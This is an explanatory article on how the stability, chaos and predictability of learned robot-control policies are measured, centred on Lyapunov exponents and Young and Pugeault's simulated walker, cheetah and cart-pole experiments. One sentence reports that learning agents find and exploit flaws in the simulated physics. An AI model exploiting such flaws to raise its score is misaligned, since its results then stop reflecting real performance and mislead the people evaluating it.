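# Stability and predictability of learned robot-control policies when the state is uncertain

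## What is a learned control policy, and when is its behaviour stable or predictable?

A control policy is the rule by which a robot turns what it observes into what it does next. Engineers traditionally derive this rule from the equations of motion. For a learned policy, a computer instead uses data to adjust the weights of a neural network until its commands score well in repeated trials or match an expert's. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) credits learning from trials with extending control to machines with many moving parts and abrupt, complicated dynamics. But both learning methods optimise average performance, and a tiny measurement error can still make a policy with an excellent average behave quite differently a little later.

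### The closed loop

The standard small example is a pole on a cart. *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (Andrejev, 2026) gives the textbook version, in which a weight at the end of a stiff stick stands above a cart on a rail and can only be kept there by moving the cart. The system's state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. These numbers and the force on the cart determine what happens next under the laws of motion. The policy receives an observation, which in simulation may be the exact state. On a real cart, the observation might be a slightly rounded angle that is a few milliseconds old and a velocity calculated from the last two camera frames. The policy uses the observation to compute an action, which here is a single number, the push on the cart. The system then advances by one time step, and the policy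 receives a new observation.

With $s_t$ for the state at step $t$, $o_t$ for the observation and $a_t$ for the action,

$$o_t = h(s_t, v_t), \qquad a_t = \pi(o_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, w_t).$$

Here $h$ describes the sensors, $\pi$ the policy and $f$ the physics, while $v_t$ stands for measurement noise and $w_t$ for outside disturbances such as a draught. Schoellig and colleagues set up the general problem in this form, with different symbols. Substituting the first two equations into the third eliminates the action and leaves one rule that leads from each state to the next. This combined system is called the closed loop.

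Stability and predictability are properties of the loop and not of the network alone. The same network on a cart with a longer pole makes a different loop and may behave quite differently. Without noise, disturbances or deliberate randomness in the policy, the loop is also deterministic: the starting state settles everything that follows. (It does not follow that anyone can forecast it, since nobody knows the starting state to infinitely many decimals.)

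To train or grade a policy, a designer writes a reward function that gives each step a number, for instance close to 1 while the pole stands upright and 0 while it hangs. The return is the sum of the rewards over one trial, or episode, and the usual score of a policy is its average return over many episodes. Training typically maximises a discounted sum, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and a factor $\gamma$ just below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one, and a reward 500 steps away for less than 1%.

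### Learning by trial and learning by example

Reinforcement learning starts with a network that pushes the cart more or less at random. The algorithm runs episodes, estimates which actions led to more reward, and shifts the weights so that the policy favours those actions. Young and Pugeault allowed between one and five million training steps per policy, depending on the algorithm. Model-free reinforcement learning needs no equations of motion, only a reward and a definition of what the policy can observe and do. However, it does not by itself guarantee anything about how the resulting closed loop behaves. Schoellig and colleagues tabulate the closed-loop guarantees of each family of methods, and list "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning.

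Four algorithms recur in the evidence. Each trains, alongside the policy, a second network called a critic, which estimates how much return to expect.

- SAC (soft actor-critic), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, maximises reward plus a bonus for randomness in the actions, and reuses old experience.
- TD3 (twin delayed deep deterministic policy gradient), from Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger's *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains two critics, uses the lower of their two estimates, and updates the policy less often than the critics.
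- PPO (proximal policy optimisation), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues' *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), alternates fresh trials with policy updates, and clips its objective so that large changes to the policy bring no extra gain.
- Dreamer V3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, learns a model of the environment and improves the policy on futures that the model generates.

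Haarnoja and colleagues call SAC "very stable", by which they mean that training runs with different random seeds end with similar scores. These scores do not show whether the trained policy makes a stable closed loop.

Behaviour cloning trains a policy from demonstrations instead of a reward. An expert, such as a person with a joystick, keeps the pole up while each observation is recorded with the action the expert took. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) then describes choosing a network and a loss function that measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions, and fitting the network to the demonstrations by regression. The loss is an average over the demonstrations, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) points out, so it covers only the situations the expert encountered. If the expert never lets the pole lean past five degrees, the demonstrations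 contain no example of what to do at ten. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) therefore warns that "low imitation error does not guarantee closed-loop success".

### The simulated tasks

Most of the evidence comes from simulation, and much of it from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of tasks that run on the MuJoCo physics engine. Tassa and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMind Control Suite*, gave the tasks a common reward scale so that researchers could compare and average scores across them. Each step earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the total reward, or return, is at most 1,000. Tunyasuvunakool, Muldal and colleagues (2020), in *dm_control*, add that a perfect score is usually out of reach but that anything below 800 is certainly suboptimal. An episode continues after the robot falls over, and the robot can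 still earn reward.

| Task | Numbers in the state | Numbers in the action | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 1 | Pole upright; it starts near upright in "balance" and hanging in "swingup" |
| Walker (two legs, moves in a plane) | 18 | 6 | Torso upright and high enough; "walk" and "run" add forward speed |
| Cheetah (two legs, moves in a plane) | 18 | 6 | Forward speed, up to 10 metres per second |
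| Humanoid | 54 | 21 | "Stand", "walk" and "run" at 0, 1 and 10 metres per second |

In nearly all of these tasks, a single observation is enough by default to recover the full state, so noise and missing information enter only when an experimenter adds them. In Young and Pugeault's experiments, the physics is also deterministic, as is the policy during testing, so two runs diverge only if their starting states differ. A simulator can itself become unstable because it advances in finite time steps. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues remark that learning agents are very good at finding and exploiting such flaws. They ran several algorithms on every task and revised the task designs until the physics was stable.

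### Five properties that are easy to confuse

The literature uses "robust", "stable" and "safe" loosely. Young and Pugeault, for example, define a robust policy as one that keeps up consistent behaviour and reliable performance under noise or attack, and call the same thing stability in their next sentence. It helps to keep five properties apart:

- High average return: the policy scores well over many episodes.
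- Robustness: the return stays high when something disturbs the loop, such as sensor noise or a shove.
- Stability: after a disturbance, the trajectory converges back to a target or to the path it would otherwise have taken.
- Predictability: someone with an imperfect measurement of the present state can forecast future states.
- Safety: the system never enters a forbidden state.

Control theorists also use "stable" for the weaker property that trajectories which start close stay close, and say "asymptotically stable" when they also converge. The definition must also specify what the trajectories converge to. *Physical AI: Concepts, Techniques, and Challenges* (2026) lists an equilibrium, a trajectory, a set and an orbit. For the pole, the natural choice is the upright position at rest. For a walking robot, which never rests, it is the gait. Incremental stability, a stricter notion, compares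 any two trajectories with each other and needs no target.

A policy can be stable but useless. If it applies no force and the hinge has some friction, the pole hangs down, every disturbance dies out, and the return is close to zero. *GIFT* (Young and Pugeault, 2026) reports a somewhat similar result for SAC and PPO policies trained on the humanoid's walking task. SAC reached an average return of 919.6 and PPO only 27.6, but neighbouring trajectories separated at an estimated exponential rate (the Lyapunov exponent, a measure of sensitivity) of 0.19 under SAC and 0.012 under PPO. Return and sensitivity therefore rank the two policies in opposite orders, and choosing by sensitivity alone would select a humanoid that barely walks.

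Conversely, a policy can earn a good return without being predictable, even on the cart. In Young and Pugeault's 2024 experiments, Dreamer V3 averaged 978.6 out of 1,000 on cart-pole balance. When they started the system from two states only $10^{-4}$ units apart, the trajectories diverged and kept circling differently within a region of high reward, but the sequences of rewards converged. The return was therefore robust, in a limited sense, to this small disturbance, although a forecast of the cart's position would have failed.

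Predictability also does not require convergence, because a forecast stays as accurate as the initial measurement if the error stays constant. For example, if a motionless cart is left alone with its pole hanging down, an error of one millimetre in its measured position will still be one millimetre an hour later.

*Survey on safe robot control via learning* (2025) uses an oven to illustrate the difference between safety and stability. Safety might mean that the temperature never reaches 400°F, and stability that it settles at the 200°F the cook set. An oven that swings between 150°F and 350°F indefinitely is safe but not stable, while one that overshoots to 450°F before settling at 200°F is stable but not safe. Safety and stability are much more closely linked in a Segway-like robot, because losing balance can throw the rider.

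Safety also requires avoiding states from which a later violation is inevitable. For example, a cart may still be on its rail but moving towards the end too fast to brake in time. Schoellig and colleagues therefore define safety through forward invariance, which requires a set of permitted states that the loop never leaves once it is inside. Trials cannot prove that the loop will never leave. *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?* (2026) notes that a system can fail after a million successful runs, and that penalising violations in the reward is not enough, since the optimised policy may still violate the limits if reward earned elsewhere outweighs the penalty.

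### Where the loop ends up

Left to run, a deterministic closed loop generally does one of four things (mathematicians distinguish a few more).

The controlled system may settle at a fixed point, with the pole upright, the cart stopped, and the effect of a small nudge dying away. This is the desired behaviour for a balancing policy, and the SAC and TD3 policies in Young and Pugeault's cart-pole tests converged this way.

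The cart may settle into a repeating cycle, rocking left and right at a constant rhythm. A regular walking gait is also a cycle. If the cycle attracts nearby trajectories, the motion returns to it after a small push, but may remain permanently a little ahead of or behind its original timing.

In bounded chaos, the cart and pole keep moving within a limited region without ever exactly repeating themselves, and two almost identical starts lead to unrelated places within that region. The motion can look random but is deterministic. Dreamer V3's circling on the balance task is a mild example. An observer can be confident that the pole will still be up in a minute but can't predict which way it will lean.

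In the last case, divergence, the motion leaves every bounded region, as when a cart accelerates forever along an endless rail. In practice, divergence usually appears as a crash or a fall, because real rails end, and floors and joint limits stop most other motions.

Policies that behave very differently can have the same average return, because the reward discards most of the state. In the Control Suite's pendulum task, the reward is 1 for each step with the pole within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise. A pole that stands still, one that swings regularly between 20 degrees left and 20 degrees right, and one that moves erratically between the same limits all produce the same reward. Averaging over episodes also hides how much the return varies between them. A mean of 950 could come from a hundred episodes of 950 each, or from 95 that earned the maximum of 1000 and five that earned nothing.

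Rewards for bigger robots leave more of the state unconstrained. The walking humanoid's state has 54 numbers, but its reward constrains only the height, angle and speed of the torso. Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues observe that many styles of movement solve the humanoid tasks, including running backwards or sideways. Young and Pugeault (2026) see this as a source of chaos, because training gives the policy no reason to control what the reward ignores. In their view, behaviour converges only when the reward constrains every dimension of the state. Such a reward may be necessary for convergence, but it is not sufficient. The cart-pole reward, by their own earlier description, favours holding the system at a fixed location, yet Dreamer V3 still wandered.

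Young (2026), in *Reinforcement learning at the edge of chaos*, argues that this kind of unpredictability is a key reason why reinforcement learning is still rare outside simulation. How far that is true depends on how often policies with good returns are this sensitive, and on how much the sensitivity matters when a robot knows its state only roughly. If it matters, can training, proof or testing make a robot's behaviour predictable enough to rely on near people?

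## How is erratic behaviour measured?

Researchers usually measure sensitivity by running the same closed loop twice from almost the same state and recording how fast the two runs separate. While the gap is small, it tends to grow or shrink by some typical factor per step, so researchers express sensitivity as an exponential rate, the Lyapunov exponent.

### Lyapunov exponents

Write the closed loop without noise as $s_{t+1} = F(s_t)$. Let $\delta_0$ be the difference between two starting states and $\delta_t$ the difference after $t$ steps. Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023), in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, define the maximal Lyapunov exponent as

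$$\lambda_1 = \limsup_{t\to\infty}\ \limsup_{\|\delta_0\|\to 0}\ \frac{1}{t}\,\ln\frac{\|\delta_t\|}{\|\delta_0\|}.$$

An ordinary limit can replace the limsup where one exists. A small gap grows by a factor of $e^{0.1}$, or about 10.5%, per step if $\lambda_1 = 0.1$ per step, and shrinks by about 9.5% per step if $\lambda_1 = -0.1$.

The order of the two limits matters. If the states stay in a bounded region, a gap of fixed initial size must eventually stop growing, so its logarithm divided by $t$ cannot approach a positive number as $t$ increases. Taking the limit of a small initial gap first lets the gap grow for as long as necessary.

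A state of $n$ numbers has $n$ exponents, $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_n$. Imagine a tiny ball of possible starting states. The loop stretches the ball in some directions and squeezes it in others, so it becomes an ellipsoid whose $i$-th axis changes in length roughly as $e^{\lambda_i t}$. The ball's volume then changes at a rate equal to the sum of the exponents:

$$\lambda_\Sigma = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i, \qquad V_t \approx V_0\, e^{\lambda_\Sigma t}.$$

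Young and Pugeault (2024) classify closed loops by the signs of these two numbers.

| Maximal exponent | Sum of exponents | Class | Two nearby starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Stable | Converge |
| Positive | Negative | Chaotic | Separate exponentially, but stay in a limited region |
| Positive | Positive | Unstable | Separate exponentially without limit |

This is a useful rule of thumb, but the sum does not determine whether the motion stays bounded. If a system consists of two numbers, and at every step the first doubles and the second falls to a quarter of its value, the exponents are $\ln 2$ and $-\ln 4$. Their sum is negative, yet the first number grows without bound. The rule can also fail in the other direction. In a system with a single number, the sum is just the one exponent, so the table would class every such system with a positive exponent as unstable. But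 some of these systems, such as the logistic map below, are chaotic and never leave the interval from 0 to 1. An experimenter therefore has to check boundedness separately, for instance by looking at the trajectories.

Mathematicians also require more than a positive exponent to call a system chaotic. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) adopts a definition that also requires that the motion can get from any part of the region to any other, and that repeating orbits lie arbitrarily close to every point. Applied scientists mostly test only for sensitivity to initial conditions, and so do robot-learning researchers.

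### Estimating the exponents

A computer can't take the limits directly, and running two copies for a long time doesn't work because, in a chaotic loop, the gap between them soon reaches the size of the whole region and stops growing. Extra copies don't reveal the other exponents, because every small difference gradually turns towards the direction of fastest growth. The standard remedy is an algorithm that Giancarlo Benettin and three co-authors published in 1980. Young and Pugeault's version works as follows for the two-legged walker, whose state has 18 numbers.

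1. Choose a starting state and make 18 copies of it. In each copy, change a different one of the 18 numbers by $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$.
2. Run the original and all the copies forward for $\tau = 10$ steps under the same policy.
3. Subtract the original's state from each copy's state, which gives 18 difference vectors. Make them perpendicular by the Gram–Schmidt procedure: leave the first vector alone, remove from the second whatever part lies along the first, remove from the third whatever lies along the first two, and so on. Record the length $\ell_{i,k}$ of each resulting vector, where $k$ is the number of the round.
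4. Rescale every vector to length $\varepsilon$, place new copies at these offsets around the original's current state, and repeat.
5. After $K = 100$ rounds, or 1,000 steps, average the logarithms of the growth:

$$\lambda_i \approx \frac{1}{K\tau}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln\frac{\ell_{i,k}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For example, if the first vector becomes five times longer in every 10-step round, the maximal exponent is $\ln 5 / 10 \approx 0.16$ per step. Gram–Schmidt never changes the first vector's direction, so this vector can turn towards the direction of fastest growth and therefore gives the maximal exponent. Young and Pugeault repeated the procedure from 20 starting states for each trained policy.

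The Jacobian method replaces the displaced copies with derivatives. A difference $w_t$ that is small enough changes linearly, as $w_{t+1} = J_t w_t$, where the matrix $J_t$ contains the derivatives of the next state with respect to the present one. By the chain rule,

$$J_t = \frac{\partial f}{\partial s} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial a}\,\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial o}\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial s}.$$

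The first term describes the physics with the action held fixed. The second describes the policy's contribution, where a small change in the state changes the observation, then the action, and then the next state. A network whose output varies steeply with its input makes the second term large, which can either damp or amplify a difference. The rest of the method is as before, with regular rescaling to prevent numerical overflow.

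According to Skokos, researchers first estimated exponents from pairs of nearby runs, but largely stopped once they found that derivatives were more reliable and efficient. Using derivatives also avoids having to choose an initial distance between runs. The better method for robots is less clear, because the derivatives must come from a simulator with many contacts, while nearby runs only require setting the simulator's state and running it. Young and Pugeault used nearby runs in 2024 and derivatives (the Jacobian method) for *GIFT* in 2026, so small differences between the two sets of exponents may come from the change in method.

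Calculating the full set of exponents takes a lot of computation. *A comparative study of computation of Lyapunov spectra with different algorithms* gives the number of coupled equations as $n(n+1)$ for the derivative version in continuous time, or 20 for the cart-pole, 342 for the walker and 2,970 for the humanoid. The maximal exponent alone needs only $2n$ equations, or 108 for the humanoid, because one randomly chosen difference vector is almost always enough. *Strong Fast Invertibility and Lyapunov Exponents for Linear Systems* (2021) describes Benettin's algorithm as the most common method but says its sources of error are still not fully understood. *Chaos in time delay systems, an educational review* (2019) points to the numerical limits of the Gram–Schmidt step in particular.

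Both methods assume a deterministic loop. If the policy adds random noise to its actions, as SAC does during training, the experimenter must either switch the noise off or decide whether to give both runs the same random numbers. Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues warn in *Predictability* that using the same or different random numbers can give very different results.

### The prediction horizon

An exponent becomes easier to interpret as a length of time. Suppose that a sensor measures the state with an error $d$, and that a forecast is useful as long as its error stays below $D$. While the error is small it grows as $d\,e^{\lambda t}$. Setting this equal to $D$ and solving for $t$ gives the prediction horizon:

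$$t = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{D}{d}.$$

The Lyapunov time, $1/\lambda$, is the time in which an error grows by a factor of $e \approx 2.7$. Predictions can stay useful for much longer than this when the initial measurement is good. If $d$ is a millionth of $D$, the horizon is almost 14 Lyapunov times. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz, 2026) describes the Lyapunov time as the horizon beyond which predictions are effectively meaningless, which is too pessimistic in such cases.

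The logistic map is a textbook example of chaos in a single number:

$$s_{t+1} = 4\,s_t\,(1 - s_t), \qquad 0 \le s_t \le 1.$$

We can work out its exponent by hand by substituting $s_t = \sin^2\theta_t$. The right-hand side becomes $4\sin^2\theta_t\cos^2\theta_t = \sin^2(2\theta_t)$, so each step doubles the angle. Any small error in the angle also doubles, so $\lambda = \ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per step. An error of one millionth reaches order one after $\ln(10^6)/\ln 2 \approx 20$ steps.

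The doubling holds for $s$ itself only on average. Starting from $s_0 = 0.3$, the first five steps multiply a tiny error by about 1.6, 2.7, 0.3, 4.0 and 3.8 (ignoring signs). The error shrinks in the third step, and after five steps it has grown about 20-fold instead of 32-fold. A forecast from a particular state may therefore stay accurate for more or fewer steps than the exponent implies.

Some long-run statistics remain predictable after the horizon has passed. Rudd-Jones and colleagues illustrate this with the same map: trajectories from two nearby starting points soon become unrelated, but the share of time spent in each part of the interval settles to a fixed distribution. For a robot, one might similarly predict that the torso will spend 95% of the next hour above a certain height, but not when it will dip below.

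Young and Pugeault estimate an exponent of 0.1614 per step for a walker controlled by Dreamer V3. At that rate, an initial error of 0.0001 reaches one after $\ln(10^4)/0.1614 \approx 57$ steps. A sensor ten times better adds only $\ln(10)/0.1614 \approx 14$ steps, and one a hundred times better adds 29. Better sensors extend the prediction horizon only slightly because it grows with the logarithm of their accuracy, whereas halving the exponent doubles it.

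These exponents are rates per environment step (one action of the policy), not per second. A demonstration in the same paper supports this reading. Two walkers controlled by SAC started with torso angles 0.001 degrees apart and visibly diverged after about 50 steps. At 0.16 per step, the gap would have grown about 3,000-fold by then, to 3 degrees. At 0.16 per ten-step round, it would only have roughly doubled.

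Dividing the exponent by the duration of a step in seconds converts it to a rate per second. If a step lasts 25 milliseconds, 0.16 per step is 6.4 per second, and the 57 steps take 1.4 seconds. With steps of 10 milliseconds, they would take 0.57 seconds. Comparisons between policies that act at different rates should therefore use exponents per second, or the faster policy will look more predictable than it is.

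The horizon formula treats growth as exponential all the way up to $D$, although this strictly holds only for infinitesimal errors. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* deals with larger ones through a finite-size exponent. Let $T_r(\delta)$ be the time that an error of size $\delta$ takes to grow by a factor $r$. Then

$$\lambda(\delta) = \frac{\ln r}{\langle T_r(\delta)\rangle}, \qquad t = \int_d^D \frac{1}{\lambda(\delta)}\,\frac{d\delta}{\delta},$$

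where the angle brackets stand for an average along the trajectory. With a constant $\lambda$ the integral reduces to the simple formula. Larger errors usually grow more slowly, in which case the true horizon is longer. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that errors grow at 0.16 per step up to a size of 0.01 and at half that rate afterwards. An error of 0.0001 then takes about 86 steps to reach one, where the simple formula gives 58.

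The formula also assumes that the forecaster knows the equations exactly and that no new disturbances occur. Boffetta and colleagues treat uncertainty about the equations as a separate limit on prediction. On a real robot, where friction and payload are never known precisely, this limit may be tighter than the formula's.

### Incremental stability

Incremental stability, the convergence of any two trajectories, is roughly the opposite of chaos. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, use a version with the cumbersome name of exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Let $u_t$ be a disturbance added to the policy's action, and consider two runs, one marked with a prime. The loop has the property if there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $0 < \rho < 1$ such that, for every pair of starting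 states and every pair of disturbance sequences,

$$\|s_t - s_t'\| \;\le\; C\rho^{\,t-1}\,\|s_1 - s_1'\| \;+\; C\sum_{k=1}^{t-1}\rho^{\,t-1-k}\,\|u_k - u_k'\|.$$

The first term on the right is the effect of starting in different places, which decays at the rate $\rho$. The second adds up the effects of all differences in disturbance so far, with older ones counting for less. The constant $C$ allows a gap to widen for a while before it closes.

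If $C = 2$ and $\rho = 0.9$, an initial gap of 0.0001 must shrink to at most about 0.000001 after 50 steps. If one run also receives disturbances of up to 0.01 at every step and the other receives none, the disturbances add at most $0.01 \times C/(1-\rho) = 0.2$ to the gap, however long the run. In a chaotic loop, the gap is limited only by the size of the whole region of motion.

Incremental stability implies a negative maximal exponent. When the disturbances are equal, the second term vanishes, and taking logarithms and dividing by $t$ gives $\lambda_1 \le \ln\rho$, which is about $-0.105$ in the example. A negative exponent does not imply incremental stability, because the exponent describes only infinitesimal differences around one trajectory, while the inequality covers all pairs of starting states, including distant ones. For example, a balancing policy can have a negative exponent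 near the upright position and still drop a pole that starts at 40 degrees.

The inequality is correspondingly harder to establish. Although a single pair of runs can refute particular values of $C$ and $\rho$, no finite number of pairs can confirm them. For many robots it is also unrealistic to require the property globally, and Zhang and colleagues note that their results can be adapted to a local version.

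### Measures that need no exponent

Exponents are abstract, and someone deciding whether to use a robot may care more about how often it falls. Simpler statistics often measure this better.

One measure is the spread of the return across starting states, especially the lower tail. The average return over the worst 5% of episodes summarises that tail. In the earlier example, both policies have a mean return of 950, but this average is 950 for the policy whose return is always 950 and zero for the one whose return is zero in 5% of episodes.

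Common ways of reporting results hide this difference. Young and Pugeault give the interquartile mean of the return, which averages the middle half of the results. This is sensible for comparing training algorithms, because a few extreme runs do not distort it, but it discards the 20 worst of 80 test episodes. In the example with five total failures, the interquartile mean is a perfect 1,000. Small samples can also miss rare failures. A policy that fails in 1% of episodes has about a 45% chance of completing 80 episodes without a failure.

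A wide spread in return can come from sensitivity to small changes in the starting state, or from some starts being harder than others. To separate the two, an experimenter can displace a single start slightly in many ways and measure the spread in return across the resulting episodes.

Jerkiness measures how abruptly the policy changes its commands, for example as the average change from one action to the next:

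$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|a_{t+1} - a_t\|.$$

Engineers can compute the jerkiness of a policy's actions from a real robot's log, without a second run or access to the full state. Jerkiness bears directly on wear, heat and noise in the motors, but it is a poor substitute for a Lyapunov exponent. A double pendulum with its motors off can swing chaotically while the action stays at zero. A controller that switches a motor between full power and off, as a thermostat does, is extremely jerky but may still produce a perfectly regular cycle.

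The third option is to start pairs of runs a distance $d$ apart and measure the gap between them after a fixed time, say, 100 steps. The result is in physical units, such as centimetres of foot position, and the experimenter can choose the time to suit the task. For example, a robot that measures its state every second may not need to be predictable for a minute.

Zhang and colleagues use a related measure to compare a learned policy with its expert. They run both from the same starting state and add up the squared differences in state and action over a fixed number of steps, counting at most 1 for each step. The cap keeps a rare runaway episode from dominating the average. The same sum can also compare two runs of one policy from slightly different starting states.

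Plotting the gap at every step is better still. Skokos recounts that Michel Hénon and Carl Heiles distinguished chaotic from regular orbits by tracking the distance between orbits that started close together, before it was routine to compute Lyapunov exponents. The distance grew roughly in proportion to time in regular motion and exponentially in chaotic motion. Exponential growth appears as a straight rising line on a logarithmic scale. The plot also shows where the growth stops and whether it was steady or came from a single jump.

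### How exponents can mislead

Even a walking robot with a perfect gait has a maximal exponent of at least zero. If it is moved one centimetre forward, it will normally stay one centimetre ahead, because nothing on a flat floor pulls it back. A shift in its timing also persists. Skokos explains the timing effect more generally. In continuous motion that never comes to rest, a difference along the direction of motion does not grow exponentially, so at least one exponent must be zero. Forward position adds another zero exponent.

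The table of signs therefore has no row for a good walker, unless the walker's policy follows a clock and a map. Young and Pugeault count a zero exponent as stable, but a gap with a zero exponent need not shrink. This also applies to their untouched baseline systems, which all had a maximal exponent of zero. A steady gait cannot satisfy the inequality for incremental stability, because the inequality requires all differences to shrink to zero and the gait's gaps in timing and position persist.

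A fairer test leaves out forward position and compares the runs once per stride, when the left foot lands. If the gait repeats exactly, one fixed matrix describes how a stride changes small differences between runs. Each eigenvalue $\mu$ of this matrix corresponds to an exponent $\ln|\mu|/T$, where $T$ is the duration of a stride. The gait attracts nearby motions if all eigenvalues, apart from those for phase and forward position, have magnitude less than 1.

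A positive exponent, conversely, does not always mean chaos. Wang and colleagues give a minimal example in which the loop multiplies a single number by $\theta > 1$ at each step and then clips it to the range from $-1$ to $1$. A number that starts at exactly zero stays there, but the exponent at zero is $\ln\theta$, which is positive because any slight displacement grows by a factor of $\theta$ per step. The motion is not chaotic, since every positive start eventually reaches 1 and remains there. With $\theta = 2$, a start at 0.001 does so in ten steps. An uncontrolled pole balanced on its tip also has a positive exponent without being chaotic. Estimating the exponent from many starts, and running each long enough for the motion to settle, makes it less likely that such cases are mistaken for chaos.

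The walker's state mixes metres, radians, metres per second and radians per second, so the length of a difference vector depends on how each is weighted. The weighting does not affect the long-run growth rate. Skokos shows that changing the measure of length multiplies the length by a bounded factor, whose logarithm becomes negligible when divided by a large $t$.

The choice of units still has some effect on an estimate from a finite run. Expressing the angles in degrees instead of radians, with everything else unchanged, can shift an estimate over 1,000 steps by up to $\ln(57.3)/1000 \approx 0.004$ per step. That is small relative to an exponent of 0.16 but large relative to one of 0.005.

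Scaling matters more for the prediction horizon, because the tolerated error $D$ has to be physically meaningful. An error of "one" could be a metre in torso height, which is a fall, or one radian per second in ankle speed, which may be harmless. Stating a separate tolerance for each quantity that matters is clearer.

Foot contacts cause a different problem, because the definition of an exponent assumes that small differences change smoothly. Suppose two perfectly elastic balls fall from heights of 1 metre and 1.001 metres. The first hits the floor about a quarter of a millisecond before the second. During that interval, one ball is moving up and the other down, each at over 4 metres per second, so their velocities differ by almost 9 metres per second, however close their starting heights. Once both have bounced, the difference is small again. An estimate that samples this interval would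 record very large growth in the difference.

The derivative method handles an impact with a saltation matrix, which carries a small difference between runs across the impact and accounts for their slightly different contact times. *Saltation Matrices* (2023) presents it as the essential tool for linearising hybrid systems, which combine smooth motion with sudden events. The matrix cannot help when a tiny difference decides whether contact happens at all. If a toe just clears a step in one run and catches it in the other, the runs immediately separate by a large amount, and no exponential rate describes the jump. In such cases, the gap between the runs at a fixed time is a less misleading measure.

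Finally, every published exponent is an estimate from a finite run, and the relative error is largest for the most regular motion. If a gap grows only in proportion to time, its true exponent is zero, but the estimate after $t$ steps is roughly $\ln t / t$, which is 0.007 after 1,000 steps. *GIFT* reports an exponent of 0.0034 for a humanoid after extra training for stability. By this estimate, distinguishing that value from zero would take a run of more than about 2,300 steps.

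Young and Pugeault checked for convergence in 2024 and found that their estimates levelled off as they increased the number of rounds to 100. But they didn't check longer runs, and a slow drift towards zero can look level. Their runs also began from the tasks' initial states, so the first rounds partly measured how the walker settled into a gait rather than the gait itself.

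## Do reinforcement-learned policies with high returns behave chaotically?

Policies with high returns often behave chaotically in simulated legged robots, though how strongly depends on the task and the training algorithm. Most of the evidence comes from two sets of experiments by Young and Pugeault, from 2024 and 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on a real robot.

### Seven tasks and three algorithms

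In 2024, Young and Pugeault trained SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, with three random seeds each, on seven Control Suite tasks: pushing a point mass to a target in a plane, balancing the cart-pole, swinging it up, making the two-legged walker stand, walk and run, and making the cheetah run. They added a controller that does nothing as a baseline, then ran Benettin's algorithm on each policy with the settings described earlier.

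SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all scored far above the baseline. With no action, the maximal Lyapunov exponent was zero on every task. SAC and TD3 made it negative on the point mass and both cart-pole tasks, so nearby trajectories converged. Dreamer V3 made it slightly positive on the same tasks. On the walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced a positive maximal exponent and a negative sum of exponents, which Young and Pugeault classify as chaos.

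They give exact figures for Dreamer V3, averaged over the three training runs. The last column below follows from the exponent.

| Task | Average return (of 1,000) | Maximal exponent per step | Steps for a small error to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point mass | 869.5 | 0.0326 | 71 |
| Cart-pole balance | 978.6 | 0.0249 | 92 |
| Cart-pole swingup | 781.4 | 0.0149 | 155 |
| Walker stand | 973.0 | 0.1688 | 14 |
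| Walker walk | 948.6 | 0.1614 | 14 |
| Walker run | 646.3 | 0.1345 | 17 |
| Cheetah run | 737.7 | 0.0337 | 68 |

A high return doesn't rule out chaos, since the standing walker has the second-highest return and the highest exponent. The exponents also don't fit neatly with Young and Pugeault's distinction between simple and complex tasks. The cheetah's state has 18 numbers and the point mass's only four, but their exponents are almost the same. The swingup exponent is small enough to doubt, because even regular motion can produce an estimate of about 0.007 over 1,000 steps.

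A small difference in the starting state can also affect a policy's return. The two SAC walkers from the earlier example started with torso angles 0.001 degrees apart. Their rewards were visibly different after about 50 steps, and their returns differed noticeably.

To measure this effect across tasks, Young and Pugeault treated the sequence of rewards as a trajectory and calculated a single exponent for it. The exponent was negative on the three simple tasks, even under Dreamer V3, and positive on all the walker and cheetah tasks. Under Dreamer V3, the cart's rewards can converge even though its motion does not, if the reward is nearly constant over the region where the cart moves. The reward exponent is a less strict measure than the state exponent because the next reward depends on the whole state, not just the present reward, so two runs can earn identical rewards for a while and then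 diverge.

### SAC and PPO on the walker and humanoid

For *GIFT* in 2026, Young and Pugeault trained SAC and PPO on the walker and the humanoid, again with three seeds, and estimated exponents from 100 starting states. They used MuJoCo Playground, which has its own version of the Control Suite tasks. Before any extra training for stability, the maximal exponents per step were as follows, with 95% confidence intervals:

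| Task | Walker, SAC | Walker, PPO | Humanoid, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.043 ± 0.032 | 0.008 ± 0.002 | 0.065 ± 0.022 |
| Walk | 0.066 ± 0.017 | 0.046 ± 0.021 | 0.192 ± 0.013 |
| Run | 0.084 ± 0.036 | 0.107 ± 0.002 | 0.206 ± 0.037 |

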